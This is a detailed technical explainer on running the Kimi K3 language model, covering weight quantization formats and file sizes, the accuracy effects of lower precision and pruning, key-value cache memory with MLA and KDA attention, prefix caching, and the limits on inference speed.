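Moonshot's files contain 85,085,650,944 MXFP4 blocks, according to a count included with *Kimi-K3-NVFP4*, PatronusAI's converted version of the model. At 32 weights per block, that is 2,722,740,830,208 weights, which exactly matches the number of routed-expert parameters derived from K3's dimensions. Each block takes 17 bytes, and the remaining weights, about 57 billion, take 2 bytes each.

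| Part of K3 | Weights (billions) | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,722.7 | 4.25 | 1,446 GB |
| Everything else | 56.9 | 16 | 114 GB |
| **Whole model** | **2,779.6** | **4.49 on average** | **1,560 GB** |

According to the notes for tiny-random/kimi-k3, K3's configuration file lists every linear layer as a target for quantization, but the weight files store only the three tables of each routed expert in MXFP4. PatronusAI found attention, the shared experts, the dense layer, the output vocabulary table and the vision encoder unquantized, and hudabey adds the router, the input vocabulary table and the tables that shrink and re-expand the token's list. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) also describes several linear layers as running in BF16. The file size supports this reading, because the model would take up only about 1.48 TB if all its linear layers were in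 MXFP4.

Converting the experts to NVFP4 raises them from 4.25 to 4.5 bits per weight, which should add 85 GB, or 5.45%, to the model's size. *Kimi-K3 NVFP4A16* reports the same percentage increase, to 1.497 TiB (1.65 TB).

K3 uses nearly all of the unquantized 2% of its weights for every token. Producing one token for one user requires reading about 26 GB of expert weights and 111 GB of everything else, so the weights that Moonshot left at 16 bits account for 81% of the reading. AMD's version, *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8*, reduces attention to 8 bits and the shared experts to 4. By the same arithmetic, this shrinks the file by only 3 or 4% but cuts the reading per token by about 40%.

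### Mixed-precision files for home machines

People who run models at home mostly download files that someone else has quantized, often in the GGUF format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. These files rarely use one precision throughout, because their makers give more bits to the layers they consider sensitive. For example, Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* guide describes a 350 GB "2-bit" file that keeps important layers at 8 bits. The file averages about 2.8 bits for each of the model's roughly 1 trillion parameters.

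QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* quantizes the routed experts to 3 bits per weight in the first 32 expert layers, 2 bits in the next 59 and 4 bits in the last one. It leaves all other weights as Moonshot released them. Including the scales, the experts average 2.50 bits per weight and take up 850 GB. The 114 GB of unquantized weights bring the total to about 965 GB.

A file's label is a poor guide to its size, so the following table gives the average size per weight for several versions of K3, calculated from the file sizes. The Unsloth sizes come from its K3 guide and from *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a blog post with the same title as hudabey's page.

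| Version of K3 | Label | Size | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi-K3 NVFP4A16* | 4-bit | 1,646 GB | 4.74 |
| Moonshot's release | 4-bit | 1,560 GB | 4.49 |
| Unsloth, Q8 | 8-bit | 1,560 GB | 4.49 |
| QuantTrio | 2.5-bit | 965 GB | 2.78 |
| Unsloth, Q2_K_XL | 2-bit | 861 GB | 2.48 |
| Unsloth, IQ2_XXS | 2-bit | 711 GB | 2.05 |
| Unsloth, IQ1_M | 1-bit | 649 GB | 1.87 |
| Unsloth, IQ1_S | 1-bit | 594 GB | 1.71 |

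The "8-bit" file is no larger than Moonshot's own because most of the weights had only 4 bits of information to begin with. Atomic Chat's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* states that all its versions start from Moonshot's MXFP4 weights. The smaller versions therefore round numbers that Moonshot had already rounded.

### What short tests show

Scores from repeated runs of the same model can differ by more than the loss from quantization that people are trying to measure. PatronusAI converted the model to a different format without changing any weights and ran it 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The scores ranged from 90.9% to 96.0% and averaged 93.0%. Settings matter even more. When PatronusAI limited answers to about 16,000 tokens instead of 65,000, one run's score fell from 96.0% to 87.4% because the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. On a test this small,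 a drop of a point or two in a single score after quantization is weak evidence that quantization made the model worse.

At 8 bits, the loss is probably very small. *KOSMOS* (2026), a paper on software for running accelerators more efficiently, cites a 2025 finding by Mishra and colleagues that MXFP8 is as accurate as BF16 for training. This result is only indirect evidence about rounding a finished model.

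The best independent measurements at 4 bits come from Lee and colleagues at POSTECH and ISTA. They converted the experts of three models to NVFP4 as a baseline for their own compression method, so they had little reason to make NVFP4 look good. They ran six short tests of general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. The following table adds two measurements from people who made quantized versions themselves, AMD's for K3 and one from *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*.

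| Model | Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Experts to NVFP4 | Average of six | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Experts to NVFP4 | Average of six | 80.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Experts to NVFP4 | Average of six | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Official 4-bit version to MXFP4 | MMLU | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Attention to 8 bits, shared experts to 4 | GSM8K | 96.8% | 96.4% |

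A loss of about one point is typical. The difference AMD measured for K3 is six of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues also rounded the activations in the experts to 4 bits, so the loss from rounding the weights alone may be smaller. But Moonshot had already released K2.5 and K2.6 with 4-bit experts, so the rows for those models probably leave out most of the loss from going from 16 bits to 4.

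The averages obscure one large drop. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-397B fell from 85.1% to 78.9%, which means about 40% more wrong answers, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, did not change. The other two models lost only about a point on GSM8K. One model out of three is weak evidence that quantization harms calculation more than recall. The unquantized Qwen3.5-397B also scored below the far smaller Qwen3-30B on GSM8K, which suggests a problem with how it formats its answers, and quantization may have made that problem worse.

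Few task results are available at 3 bits and below. Unsloth reports a "top-1 accuracy" of about 90% for its 861 GB version of K3 and 78.9% for the 594 GB one. This is probably the share of positions in a text where the compressed model and the original rank the same token first. If so, the smallest version would rank a different token first at about 105 of 500 positions. Many of these differences would be harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms, but some would not. QuantTrio reports no benchmark results for its version and advises users to test it on their own work.

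### Claims of near-zero loss

Some versions are lossless. PatronusAI compared all 85 billion blocks before and after its conversion and found no changes, and hudabey found none in a random sample. These files store Moonshot's 4-bit weights in a different format and are about as large as the original. The NVFP4 version of K3 should not give better answers either, because a more precise format can't restore what the earlier rounding removed.

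The evidence for much smaller files is weaker. Unsloth's *Kimi K2* guide offers a 245 GB version of the older K2 model, down from 1.09 TB, and claims "minimal accuracy loss" for its quantization method in general. In *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, Unsloth argues that the 1-bit K3 can "work very well", based on a single prompt asking for an animation of a glass aquarium that cracks and bursts. The result shows that the model still works, which is surprising at 1.7 bits per weight, but one demonstration is very little evidence of reliability. Unsloth's own 78.9% figure also suggests that the model behaves noticeably differently from the original.

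None of the independent tests covers these very small versions of K3, so the makers' claims for 2 bits or fewer are essentially untested. The evidence does support the claim that 4-bit weights are nearly as good on short tests.

### Long reasoning and agent tasks

A model that works as an agent may take hundreds of steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If a task has 100 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that fails 0.1% of its steps completes the task 90% of the time. If quantization raises the failure rate to 0.5%, the model completes it only 61% of the time, although a short test would hardly show the difference. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because real agents often notice their mistakes and try again, but a small loss on short questions may not stay small over a long task.

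K3 is the best evidence that a model trained for 4-bit weights can do long tasks well. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, it scored 42%, against 40% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Moonshot's model card. Moonshot made these measurements itself and presumably ran K3 with the 4-bit weights it released. The scores don't show how K3 would have done at 16 bits, or how well a model would do if it were rounded to 4 bits only after training.

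PatronusAI's GPQA runs involve long reasoning, but they used the same weights as Moonshot's release, so they don't measure any loss from rounding. Lee and colleagues, AMD and *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* measured that loss only on short tests. A direct comparison would run the same long agent tasks on a 16-bit model and on 4-, 3- and 2-bit versions of it. This would take a lot of computing time, because each task is long and would have to be repeated to account for variation in scores between runs.

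### Why the savings slow down below 4 bits

Quantizing to 4 bits achieves most of the possible saving. Going from 16 bits throughout to Moonshot's format saves 4.0 TB for K3. Each further bit taken off the experts' weights saves 340 GB, and even if those weights were removed entirely, everything else would still take 114 GB. The scales also take up a larger share of storage as the weights use fewer bits. With one 8-bit scale per 32 weights, they are 6% of the storage for 4-bit weights and 11% for 2-bit weights. QuantTrio reduces this overhead by using groups of 512 weights, but then one outlier can affect many more neighbours.

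Meanwhile, the rounding errors grow quickly, because every bit removed halves the number of available values. QuantTrio measured the typical error relative to the size of the weights:

| Bits per value | Relative error | Share of weights cut to fit the range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 12.2% |

With 2 bits, there are only four values to choose from, and the typical error is nearly half the size of a typical weight. The 4-bit figure probably looks better than it should because QuantTrio started from weights that Moonshot had already rounded to 4 bits, which are much easier to reproduce. For bell-shaped data, even the best possible set of 16 values leaves an error of about 0.10. It is hard to predict from these errors in the weights how much worse the model's answers will be.

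To limit the damage, makers keep more layers at higher precision, which uses up part of the saving. This is why Unsloth's smallest "1-bit" file averages 1.71 bits. Current accelerators also have no arithmetic units for 2- or 3-bit numbers, so the software must expand the weights before multiplying. This requires specially written code and adds some work to every pass, but it does not affect the file size.

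### Removing weights or experts

A developer can also shrink a model by deleting some of its weights, which is called pruning. If the deleted weights are scattered at random, the file is hardly smaller because it has to record their positions, and the hardware can't skip them efficiently. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip deleted weights that follow a fixed pattern. In the pattern that Lee and colleagues used, the software divides each group of eight weights into four pairs and deletes two of them, which it can do in six ways.

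Deleting half the weights shrinks the file by less than half, because the file must also record which weights remain. The remaining FP4 values take an average of 2 bits per original weight. Recording which of the six patterns applies takes at least 3 bits per group, or 0.375 bits per weight, and the scales add 0.25. The total is at least 2.6 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 for ordinary NVFP4. For K3, this would give a file of about 1.0 TB, slightly larger than QuantTrio's.

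Lee and colleagues applied this to the experts of the same three models. Their method learns which pairs to delete and what values to give the remaining weights, prioritizing the inputs for which the router relies most on an expert. It kept more of the original performance than the earlier methods they tested, but still lost several times as much as NVFP4 alone.

| Model | Performance kept with NVFP4 | With half the expert weights also deleted | Best earlier method |
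|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | 99.4% | 96.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.4% | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.8% | 89.3% | 83.4% |

The largest model lost the least, which may mean that larger models have more redundant weights, though the three models also differ in other ways. Scores on school mathematics again fell more than the average. Kimi K2.5 fell from 94.4% to 88.7% on GSM8K, which roughly doubles its wrong answers, and Qwen3.5-397B fell from 85.1% to 71.7%. These tests are all short, so the loss on long tasks is unknown here too.

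A developer could also delete whole experts. This needs no special hardware, since the result is an ordinary mixture of experts with fewer experts. Removing a quarter of K3's routed experts would save about 360 GB, slightly more than taking one bit off every expert weight. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and their results don't show how well it would work, because deleting an expert removes all of its weights, while their method keeps half the weights in every expert. The loss in quality would probably depend on how the model is used. Someone who only writes code may not need the experts that rarely run on programming tasks. But because models seem to spread factual knowledge across their experts, a pruned K3 could lose many rarer facts and still do well on a programming test.

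## Memory for the context: the key-value cache

In a model with Kimi K3's dimensions, the key-value cache for a million-token text would take 4.8 TB with ordinary attention, about three times the size of K3's weights. With the attention design K3 uses, the cache takes 29 GB, about 2% of the size of the weights. The cache grows with longer texts and more simultaneous users, so its design largely determines how much work a machine can do once the weights are loaded.

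### What attention stores for each token

An attention layer turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the program does the following:

1. It multiplies the new token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token.
2. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the tokens' values, each multiplied by its share.

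A layer does this many times in parallel with different queries, and each of these parallel units is a head.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same however the text continues. The program can compute them once and keep them in the cache. It uses each query only once, then discards it. Every new token therefore adds the same amount to the cache.

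### Calculating the size

For ordinary attention, the cache takes:

**bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value**

The 2 is for the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each of those lists. The total is this figure times the number of tokens across all users.

Two older models make good examples because their designs are public. Davies and colleagues list the dimensions of both. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit values, that comes to:

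**2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes, or about 0.52 MB per token**

A text of 131,072 tokens, usually written as 128K, needs 68 GB.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and stores a single compressed list of 576 numbers per layer instead of separate keys and values, so the formula becomes:

**61 × 576 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 KB per token**

DeepSeek-V3 needs 9.2 GB to cache the same text. It is the larger model, with 671 billion parameters, but its cache is about a seventh of the size.

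### Shared heads and compressed caches

Llama 3.1 405B uses grouped-query attention, which makes its cache one-sixteenth the size it would be with the original form of attention. The model has 128 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so each group of 16 query heads shares the same keys and values. If every query head had its own, the cache for the 131,072-token text would take up 1.08 TB, more than the model's weights at 16 bits.

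DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA). For each token, an MLA layer compresses the model's list of 7,168 numbers to 512, called the latent, from which every head can derive its own key and value. Another 64 numbers record the token's position. With ordinary keys and values for its 128 heads, DeepSeek-V3 would need 4.0 MB per token, 57 times as much as with MLA. Davies and colleagues explain that the program doesn't have to expand the latents during decode, because it can merge the tables that would expand them into neighbouring tables of weights.

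### Sparse attention

Some recent models read only part of the cache for each new token. In A.X K2, the South Korean model, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the attention layer uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, that is 1.6% of a 128K-token text and 0.8% of a 256K-token text. The model scored 62.80 on LongBench, a test of long texts, before selective reading was added and 62.99 afterward, so skipping the other tokens does not appear to have hurt its performance on this test.

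This saves reading and arithmetic but no storage, because a token that the indexer skips now may be among the top 2,048 later. It also makes the cache slightly larger. In DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses the same method, the indexer stores a second set of keys for every token in addition to the latents (vLLM, 2025).

### Layers with a fixed-size state

K3 goes further and has no growing cache at all in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), in which each head keeps one table of 128 × 128 numbers, however long the text is. For each new token, the program first shrinks the old contents of the table a little, so that older information fades. It then looks up what the table returns for the new token's key and corrects it:

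**new table = faded table + β × key × (value − what the faded table returns for that key)**

The model uses the token to compute β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the correction. SGLang is an open-source program for serving models, and its explainer *Kimi K3: Architecture and SGLang Day-0 Support* illustrates why the correction is needed with a text that first places a man in Beijing and later has him move to Shanghai. If the model only added each fact to the table, a later lookup would return a blend of the two cities. The correction can replace the old city with the new one.

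Such a table can't hold everything in a long text. Two facts interfere with each other unless their keys are perpendicular, and in 128 dimensions at most 128 directions can all be perpendicular to one another. This is presumably why K3 keeps 24 layers that use a version of MLA and have ordinary access to every earlier token. Designs of this kind commonly give about one layer in four this full access. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* finds that ratio in Qwen3-Next, the Qwen3.5 models and Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear.

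### K3's cache at a million tokens

SemiAnalysis gives the dimensions needed to calculate K3's cache. Each of the 24 MLA layers has a latent of 512 numbers and an additional key of 64, so at 16 bits the part that grows is:

**24 × 576 × 2 bytes = 27,648 bytes per token**

This matches the figure of about 27 KB (in binary units) in LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). The figure in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* is 11% lower because it includes only the 512 numbers of the latent.

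The part that does not grow has 96 heads in each of 69 layers. LMSYS puts one head's table at 64 KB in binary units, or 4 bytes per number:

**69 × 96 × 128 × 128 × 4 bytes = 434 MB per user**

K3's maximum context of 1,048,576 tokens takes 29.0 GB of growing cache plus the 434 MB. The following table shows how much memory the same context would take if K3 had the same number of layers and heads but a different kind of attention.

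| Attention design | Growing cache per token | Total at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention in all 93 layers | 4.6 MB | 4,793 GB |
| MLA in all 93 layers | 107 KB | 112 GB |
| MLA in 24 layers, KDA in 69 (K3) | 27.6 KB | 29.4 GB |
| K3 with the growing cache at 8 bits | 13.8 KB | 14.9 GB |

Most of the saving comes from MLA, which makes the cache about 43 times smaller. The fixed-size layers reduce it by almost another factor of four. With MLA alone, one user's cache would take 112 GB, which would be manageable on a server that already holds 1.56 TB of weights. But 32 such users would need 3.6 TB, compared with 0.94 TB under K3's design. DeepSeek V4 also avoids keeping a full, uncompressed cache in every layer.

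For texts shorter than roughly 5,500 tokens, K3's design uses more memory than MLA alone would. The KDA tables save about 79 KB per token, but they take 434 MB even if the user has typed only one word. A hundred users with 1,000 tokens each would need 43 GB for the tables and less than 3 GB for the growing cache.

A server can also store several copies of the same cache. Splitting a model over eight GPUs usually means giving each GPU some of the attention heads, but in MLA all heads share one latent, so every GPU needs a complete copy of the cache. K3's 29 GB cache then takes up 232 GB across the eight GPUs. LMSYS describes an alternative in which each GPU stores the cache for every eighth token. According to SGLang's explainer, this raises the total context that fits on eight GPUs from about 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million.

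An agent may not need the whole context window. Moonshot's launch post reports that K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, when it could use its full million tokens. It scored 91.2 with context compaction, where the software condenses the history once it reaches 300,000 tokens. The growing cache takes up only 8.3 GB at that length. This is only one test, run by the developer, and the difference could be chance, but it suggests that compaction can save most of the memory without hurting results on some tasks.

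### Storing the cache in fewer bits

Like weights, cached values can be rounded to fewer bits. In vLLM's layout for DeepSeek-V3.2, each token takes 656 bytes per layer:

- 512 bytes for the latent, at 8 bits per number
- 16 bytes for four scaling factors, each covering 128 numbers
- 128 bytes for the 64 position numbers, which stay at 16 bits to preserve accuracy

Storing every value at 16 bits would take 1,152 bytes, so this saves 43%. Over 61 layers and 131,072 tokens, the cache shrinks from 9.2 GB to 5.2 GB, not counting the indexer's keys.

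vLLM's recipe for K3 offers an 8-bit cache too. For the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which adds sparse attention to the KDA design, vLLM supports latents in 8-bit FP8 or 4-bit NVFP4 and stores the indexer's keys in MXFP4. At NVFP4's 4.5 bits per number, the growing cache of the original K3 would take about 8 GB at full length.

The evidence that 4-bit weights work well does not directly apply to a 4-bit cache. A developer can train a model to compensate for rounded weights and then test the result, but the contents of the cache are new for every text. Rounding errors also stay in the cache, where they can affect every token the model writes afterwards. The effect would be most likely to appear in long tasks, whereas short benchmarks use very little cache.

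### When the cache outweighs the weights

The cache takes more memory than the weights when:

**users × tokens per user × cache bytes per token > total parameters × bytes per weight**

Davies and colleagues calculated total memory for several models with LIMINAL, their mathematical model of inference. They assumed 8-bit weights and cache, and the same text length for every user. The table shows their totals for 131,072 tokens per user, converted from binary units. The row for K3 is worked out in the same way from its released weights and 16-bit cache. The last column is calculated from the formula.

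| Model | Weights | One user | 32 users | Users needed for the cache to equal the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 GB | 91 GB | 757 GB | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 GB | 439 GB | 1,487 GB | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 GB | 675 GB | 818 GB | 146 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 1,564 GB | 1,690 GB | 384 |

With 32 users, the smallest model in the table needs almost as much memory as DeepSeek-V3, which has nearly ten times as many parameters. At 4,096 tokens per user, the cache adds little to the memory the larger models need, and serving 32 users raises DeepSeek-V3's total by less than 1%.

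If 53 users each fill K3's million-token window, their caches take up as much memory as the weights. With Unsloth's 594 GB version of K3, 20 users would be enough, because quantizing the weights doesn't shrink the cache. These figures cover only storage. The processor also has to read the cache for every new token, which slows decode.

### Reusing the cache for repeated text

An agent calls the model many times during a task, and each call contains the whole history so far plus the latest tool output. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, processing the full history every time would require 10.1 million tokens of prefill, although the final text has only 200,000.

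Servers avoid most of this work with prefix caching. They keep the cache after a call ends, and if a new request starts with the same tokens, they process only the part that follows. In the example, 98% of the tokens would come from the cache. The saved cache is usable only up to the first token that differs, because every later key and value depends on that token. An agent program that puts the current time at the top of its prompt would therefore lose nearly all the benefit.

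Users can also share a prefix. If 100 users of K3 have the same 10,000-token instructions, the server can store one 276 MB copy of the growing cache for those instructions instead of 100 copies totaling 27.6 GB.

Moonshot says that on its own service, more than 90% of input tokens in coding work come from the cache. It charges $0.30 per million for these tokens and $3.00 per million for the rest, so at 90% the average input price would be $0.57 per million. Prices also reflect business decisions, but a tenfold discount suggests that reuse saves Moonshot a lot of computing.

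K3's fixed-size tables make prefix caching harder. If a second user's prompt matches only the first half of a stored conversation, the server can reuse the first half of the MLA cache. The KDA tables, however, cover the whole conversation, and the server can't reverse them to an earlier point. SGLang therefore saves copies of the tables at intervals. For a new request, it starts from the last copy saved before the texts diverge and reprocesses the shared tokens after that copy. vLLM (2026) made a similar change so that K3 could reuse part of a prompt without saving the tables at every small block of tokens.

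Each copy is as large as the tables. According to LMSYS, a running request reserves room for at least four sets, or 1.7 GB. For a K3 user with 131,072 tokens, this raises the memory from 4.1 GB to 5.4 GB. Saved copies for other conversations use additional memory, but the server can delete those when memory runs short.

Another version of this problem arises in speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. If K3 rejects some of the draft, the server has to restore the tables as they were before the rejected tokens. Saving the tables after each of eight drafted tokens would take 3.5 GB per request. SGLang instead saves the inputs to each update, which take about 110 MB, and recomputes the tables from those.

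### Moving caches to slower memory

Agents also spend time waiting, such as while code compiles or a person reviews their work. With a full context, K3's cache for one waiting agent occupies 29 GB of accelerator memory. The server can delete the cache and process the text again later, or move it to the machine's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper.

vLLM's recipe for Kimi K2.6 includes an option for the second approach. By default it sets aside 236 GB of ordinary memory for each GPU process. If K2.6 stores 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, as DeepSeek-V3 does, that is room for about 3.4 million tokens at 16 bits, or 26 agents with 131,072 tokens each.

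Loading a saved cache is usually faster than recomputing it. K3's cache for 131,072 tokens is 4.1 GB, including one set of KDA tables. A 50 GB per second link, which is realistic for a current server, would transfer it in 0.08 seconds. Recomputing it takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, not counting the comparisons between tokens. Eight Rubin GPUs would need 0.85 seconds for that at their full rated 16-bit speed, and real prefill is slower. A drive that reads 5 GB per second would load the cache in 0.8 seconds, so even a drive can match or beat recomputation, especially on machines with less arithmetic speed than eight data-centre GPUs.

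Third-party software such as LMCache can also store K3's caches. LMCache's documentation warns that on a busy server, K3 may not produce exactly the same text from a stored cache as from a fresh run, because the results of its KDA layers can vary with the other requests in the batch. It recommends testing the cache by comparing benchmark scores rather than exact text, which could differ even when the cache works correctly.

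## What limits speed: memory bandwidth, arithmetic and batching

An eight-GPU server can read the weights that Kimi K3 uses for one token about 470 times per second, so in theory it could generate about 470 tokens per second for a single user. With ordinary decoding, servers with eight or 16 GPUs generate 80 to 120 tokens per second. They can also serve hundreds of users at once, because each read of the weights can be used to produce a token for every user.

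### The ceiling for one user

The ceiling on decode speed introduced earlier also has to take the user's cache into account:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active weights + cache, in bytes)**

For K3, the weights come to 137 GB per token, which is the 26 GB of routed experts at 4.25 bits plus the 111 GB of other weights at 16 bits, as calculated earlier.

More than half of the 137 GB is attention weights. LMSYS puts them at about 61 GB for the KDA layers and 11 GB for the MLA layers, which agrees with the sizes derived from K3's dimensions. Multiplying K3's 104 billion active parameters by half a byte, as its 4-bit format suggests, gives only 52 GB and would put the speed ceiling 2.6 times too high.

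NVIDIA's B200 GPU has a memory bandwidth of 8 TB per second, according to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025). If the newer B300 and GB300 have the same bandwidth, eight GPUs can read 64 TB per second. Reading 137 GB then takes 2.1 milliseconds, so the ceiling is about 470 tokens per second.

The cache has little effect on speed until the text is very long. At 100,000 tokens it adds 2.8 GB, or 2%. At a million tokens it is 29 GB, and if each of the eight GPUs keeps a complete copy, each has to read all of it. That takes 3.6 milliseconds, longer than reading the weights, and lowers the ceiling to about 170 tokens per second. Dividing the cache among the GPUs would raise the ceiling back to almost 390.

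### Why measured speeds are lower

LMSYS reached 112.5 tokens per second with K3 at batch size 1, with one sequence in progress. It doesn't name the hardware for this run, but its other K3 measurements use eight GB300 GPUs, and some of its software changes for this run rely on the links found in such systems. vLLM reports 118 tokens per second on 16 GB300s. OpenZeka's *Kimi K3 DGX B300 Inference Benchmark* (2026) tested both groups' software on one server, and Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes a provider's own tests on 16 B200s.

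| Source and software | GPUs | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, SGLang | Probably 8 GB300 | 470 | 112.5 | 24% |
| OpenZeka, vLLM | 8 B300 | 470 | 101 | 22% |
| OpenZeka, SGLang | 8 B300 | 470 | 83 | 18% |
| vLLM | 16 GB300 | 940 | 118 | 13% |
| Umans, SGLang | 16 B200 | 940 | 79.5 | 8% |

Doubling the number of GPUs doubles the maximum speed that memory bandwidth allows, but the 16-GPU systems are hardly faster than the others, and one is slower. Reading weights therefore can't take most of the time. At 112.5 tokens per second, each token takes 8.9 milliseconds, and reading the weights should take only 2.1 milliseconds.

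Most of the remaining 6.8 milliseconds comes from small delays that add up across K3's 93 layers, which a token must pass through in order. In each layer, the GPUs start a series of small programs, called kernels, and exchange partial results before they can continue. An average delay of 73 microseconds per layer would account for all 6.8 milliseconds.

LMSYS's first working version ran at 44.3 tokens per second, and the post lists what each later improvement contributed. Converting those speeds to milliseconds per token shows how much time each improvement saved.

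| Type of improvement | Speed gained (tokens/s) | Time saved per token |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer kernel launches and copies | 19.9 | 7.0 ms |
| Kernels better suited to a single token | 10.3 | 2.2 ms |
| Faster exchange between GPUs | 27.6 | 3.4 ms |
| More work done in parallel | 10.4 | 1.1 ms |

Removing launches and copies saved twice as much time as speeding up communication. Faster communication gave the largest increase in tokens per second because it came late, when each token already took less time and the same saving therefore raised the speed by more.

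vLLM found a similar problem. Before each pass, its software spent 870 microseconds preparing bookkeeping data for the KDA layers, almost as long as 16 GPUs need to read all the weights for a token. A rewrite cut this to 34 microseconds. Davies and colleagues saw the effect in a single multiplication on an H100 GPU. It should have taken 146 microseconds at the chip's memory bandwidth, but it took 736, mainly because of launch delays and waits for data.

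On machines with slower memory, the ceiling is a much better guide to actual speed. The DGX Spark desktop described earlier reached 84% of its ceiling with a 31-billion-parameter model. Reading the weights took 227 milliseconds per token, so a few milliseconds of delay made little difference. Compression can therefore help these machines much more than faster ones. AMD's version of K3 reduces the data read per token by about 40%, which could make a memory-limited desktop up to 1.7 times as fast but would save an eight-GPU server less than a millisecond out of 8.9.

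### The arithmetic for one token

To generate each token, K3 needs 208 billion FLOP, at 2 per active parameter, plus the work of comparing the new token with earlier ones. Only the 24 MLA layers make these comparisons. If each layer has 96 heads with the same dimensions as DeepSeek-V3's, the comparisons add about 5 million FLOP for every token already in the text.

After about 41,000 tokens, the comparisons need as much arithmetic as the weights do, and at the full million tokens they need 25 times as much. Even then, eight B200s would take only about 0.3 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for each token at their rated 16-bit speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. The KDA layers add less than 1% to the total, however long the text is.

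In prefill, each comparison takes only about 1.5 million FLOP. Decode takes more because it uses the merged tables described in the last section, which make each head compare longer lists of numbers. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* finds that merging makes attention up to 103 times faster in decode, where it avoids much reading and recomputation, but up to 2.2 times slower in prefill. It recommends merging the tables only for decode.

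### A 100,000-token prompt on a server and on a desktop

A prompt of 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel. On average, each token has 50,000 others before it, so the arithmetic for K3 is:

**weights: 100,000 × 208 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP**

**attention: 100,000 × 50,000 × 1.5 million ≈ 0.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP**

The total is 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. For the desktop, *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (Poperszky, 2026) gives figures of roughly 10¹² FLOP per second and 50 GB per second for a modern CPU without a GPU. The comparison assumes that the desktop has enough memory to hold K3 and that both machines run at their full rated speeds.

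| | Eight B200 GPUs | Desktop CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per second | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹² FLOP |
| Memory bandwidth | 64 TB/s | 0.05 TB/s |
| Processing the 100,000-token prompt | 1.6 seconds | 7.8 hours |
| Writing a 500-token answer | 1.1 seconds | 23 minutes |

The desktop has about 1/1,300 of the server's bandwidth but only 1/18,000 of its arithmetic speed, so the gap between them is much larger when processing the prompt than when generating the answer. More bandwidth would barely shorten the wait for the first word, because reading all 1.56 TB of K3's weights once takes the desktop only 31 seconds, and arithmetic takes the remaining hours. A desktop with a GPU is much faster, but even at 100 times the CPU's speed, the user would wait almost five minutes. Prefix caching helps only with text that the machine has already processed.

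Real servers also take longer than the table suggests. SGLang's documentation for K3 gives prefill speeds for 16 GB200 GPUs with 8,192-token prompts. With only a few requests at a time, the best arrangement processed 1,947 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate, the 16 GPUs would process 100,000 tokens in 3.2 seconds, or a little more because attention takes more computation per token as the prompt gets longer. With 32 concurrent requests, a different arrangement reached 4,550 tokens per second per GPU, roughly 40% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed.

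LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model on GB300 GPUs took 8.6 seconds to produce the first token of its answer to a 128,000-token prompt. In DeepSeek-V3's design, all 61 layers compare every pair of tokens, and at this length the comparisons take more than four times as much arithmetic as applying the weights. By the same calculation as above, K3 would need about a quarter less arithmetic than DeepSeek-V3 for such a prompt, even though it uses nearly three times as many parameters per token, because the KDA layers that save so much cache also reduce the arithmetic for long prompts.

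### Arithmetic intensity

Whether bandwidth or arithmetic limits a task depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads. For a single K3 user with a short text, this is 208 billion FLOP ÷ 137 GB, or 1.5 FLOP per byte.

A chip's ridge point is the intensity at which its arithmetic units and memory would both be fully busy. It equals the chip's arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits speed below the ridge point, and arithmetic limits it above. The table combines figures from *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* and Poperszky with the Rubin specifications given earlier.

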